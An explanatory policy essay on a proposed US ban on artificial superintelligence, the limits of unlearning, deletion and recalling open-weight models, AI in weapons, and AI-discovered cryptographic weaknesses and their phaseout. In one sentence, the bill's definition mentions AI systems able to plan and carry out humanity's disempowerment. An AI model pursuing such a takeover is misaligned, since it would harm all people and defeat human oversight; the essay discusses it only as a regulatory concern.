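In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. Beyond restricting development, it would provide for removing dangerous capabilities from AI systems and destroying any superintelligence under supervision, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Congress has not passed the bill.

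How much the bill would undo depends on how it defines superintelligence. It counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If a court agreed, companies would have to withdraw products that hundreds of millions of people use, but under a narrow reading the ban would apply only to systems that nobody has built yet.

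A little further training can restore a dangerous capability that unlearning removed. The words "easily be modified" address this weakness, because a developer could not escape the ban by hiding an ability that anyone could quickly restore. They also make it harder for a company to comply without training a new model. Requiring destruction has the same problem as the FTC's deletion orders, since a company could keep a hidden copy. American law also can't reach copies abroad, so the bill depends heavily on the agreements it directs the government to seek.

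### What could be withdrawn

A hosted frontier model can be withdrawn from service in a day. Its capability could stay unavailable for perhaps half a year if other developers carried on, and for some years if the United States and China together stopped large training runs and held back research. Such a withdrawal would delay the capability, not remove it permanently. It is possible while few companies can train such models and their data centres are easy to see, but no government has yet shown that it would accept the losses involved.

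An open-weight model cannot be recalled once people have copied it, so the only reliable time to stop one is before its release. Governments could still stop cloud companies from offering a released model and shops from selling products that use it. This would reduce casual use, much as bans on asbestos reduced demand without closing the mines. Chip limits would not add much, because the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep have enough memory to hold a model as large as DeepSeek's R1. R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and the 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes.

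The owner of a weapon can easily remove the AI inside it, but it is almost impossible for anyone else to check that the AI is gone. A drone with software that can choose a target may look identical to one without it, and the second drone's owner could install the software in minutes. Limits on use are more realistic than limits on possession, as they were for gas in 1925. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise may last even though neither side can inspect the other's compliance, because neither has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. A ban on target recognition in drones would lack that protection, because target recognition gives an army an advantage every day.

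### When the capability is a discovery

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical and "have always existed". Deleting both models would therefore leave the weaknesses in place for someone else to find, and two companies found them independently within a few months.

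Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings about encryption flaws and are keeping their methods secret. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they see no immediate threat to the public. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three American agencies said in a joint statement on 2 December that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice.

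Secrecy can only delay other researchers, because they now know that there is something to find, as they did with the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that an early warning gives defenders a chance to act first, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The remedy is to withdraw the vulnerable cryptography instead of the discovery. This is an ordinary phaseout, and it meets the conditions for reversal far better than AI does. The US standards agency NIST published a substitute in 2024, its first post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on mathematics that the weaknesses do not affect. Hardly anyone cares which algorithm protects their messages as long as it works, so the old ones have little value to their users. A company that fails to switch mostly endangers itself and its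 customers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Everyone else may take much longer to stop using a flawed technology. In 2005 Chinese cryptographers published an attack on SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. The main web browsers didn't stop accepting it for secure websites until 2017, and NIST has given US federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it.

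Old messages are a further problem. The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a rule for the threat from quantum computers that applies here too. Data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long it must stay secret, *y* is how long the switch to new encryption takes, and *z* is how long attackers need before they can break the old kind. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, the switch takes one year and attackers need four. Someone who intercepts a record today could read it in four years, six years too early, even though the hospital switched in time to protect its new records. Whether this applies to the weaknesses found in 2026 depends on which algorithms they affect. If they affect only digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, an eavesdropper's old recordings would stay unreadable.
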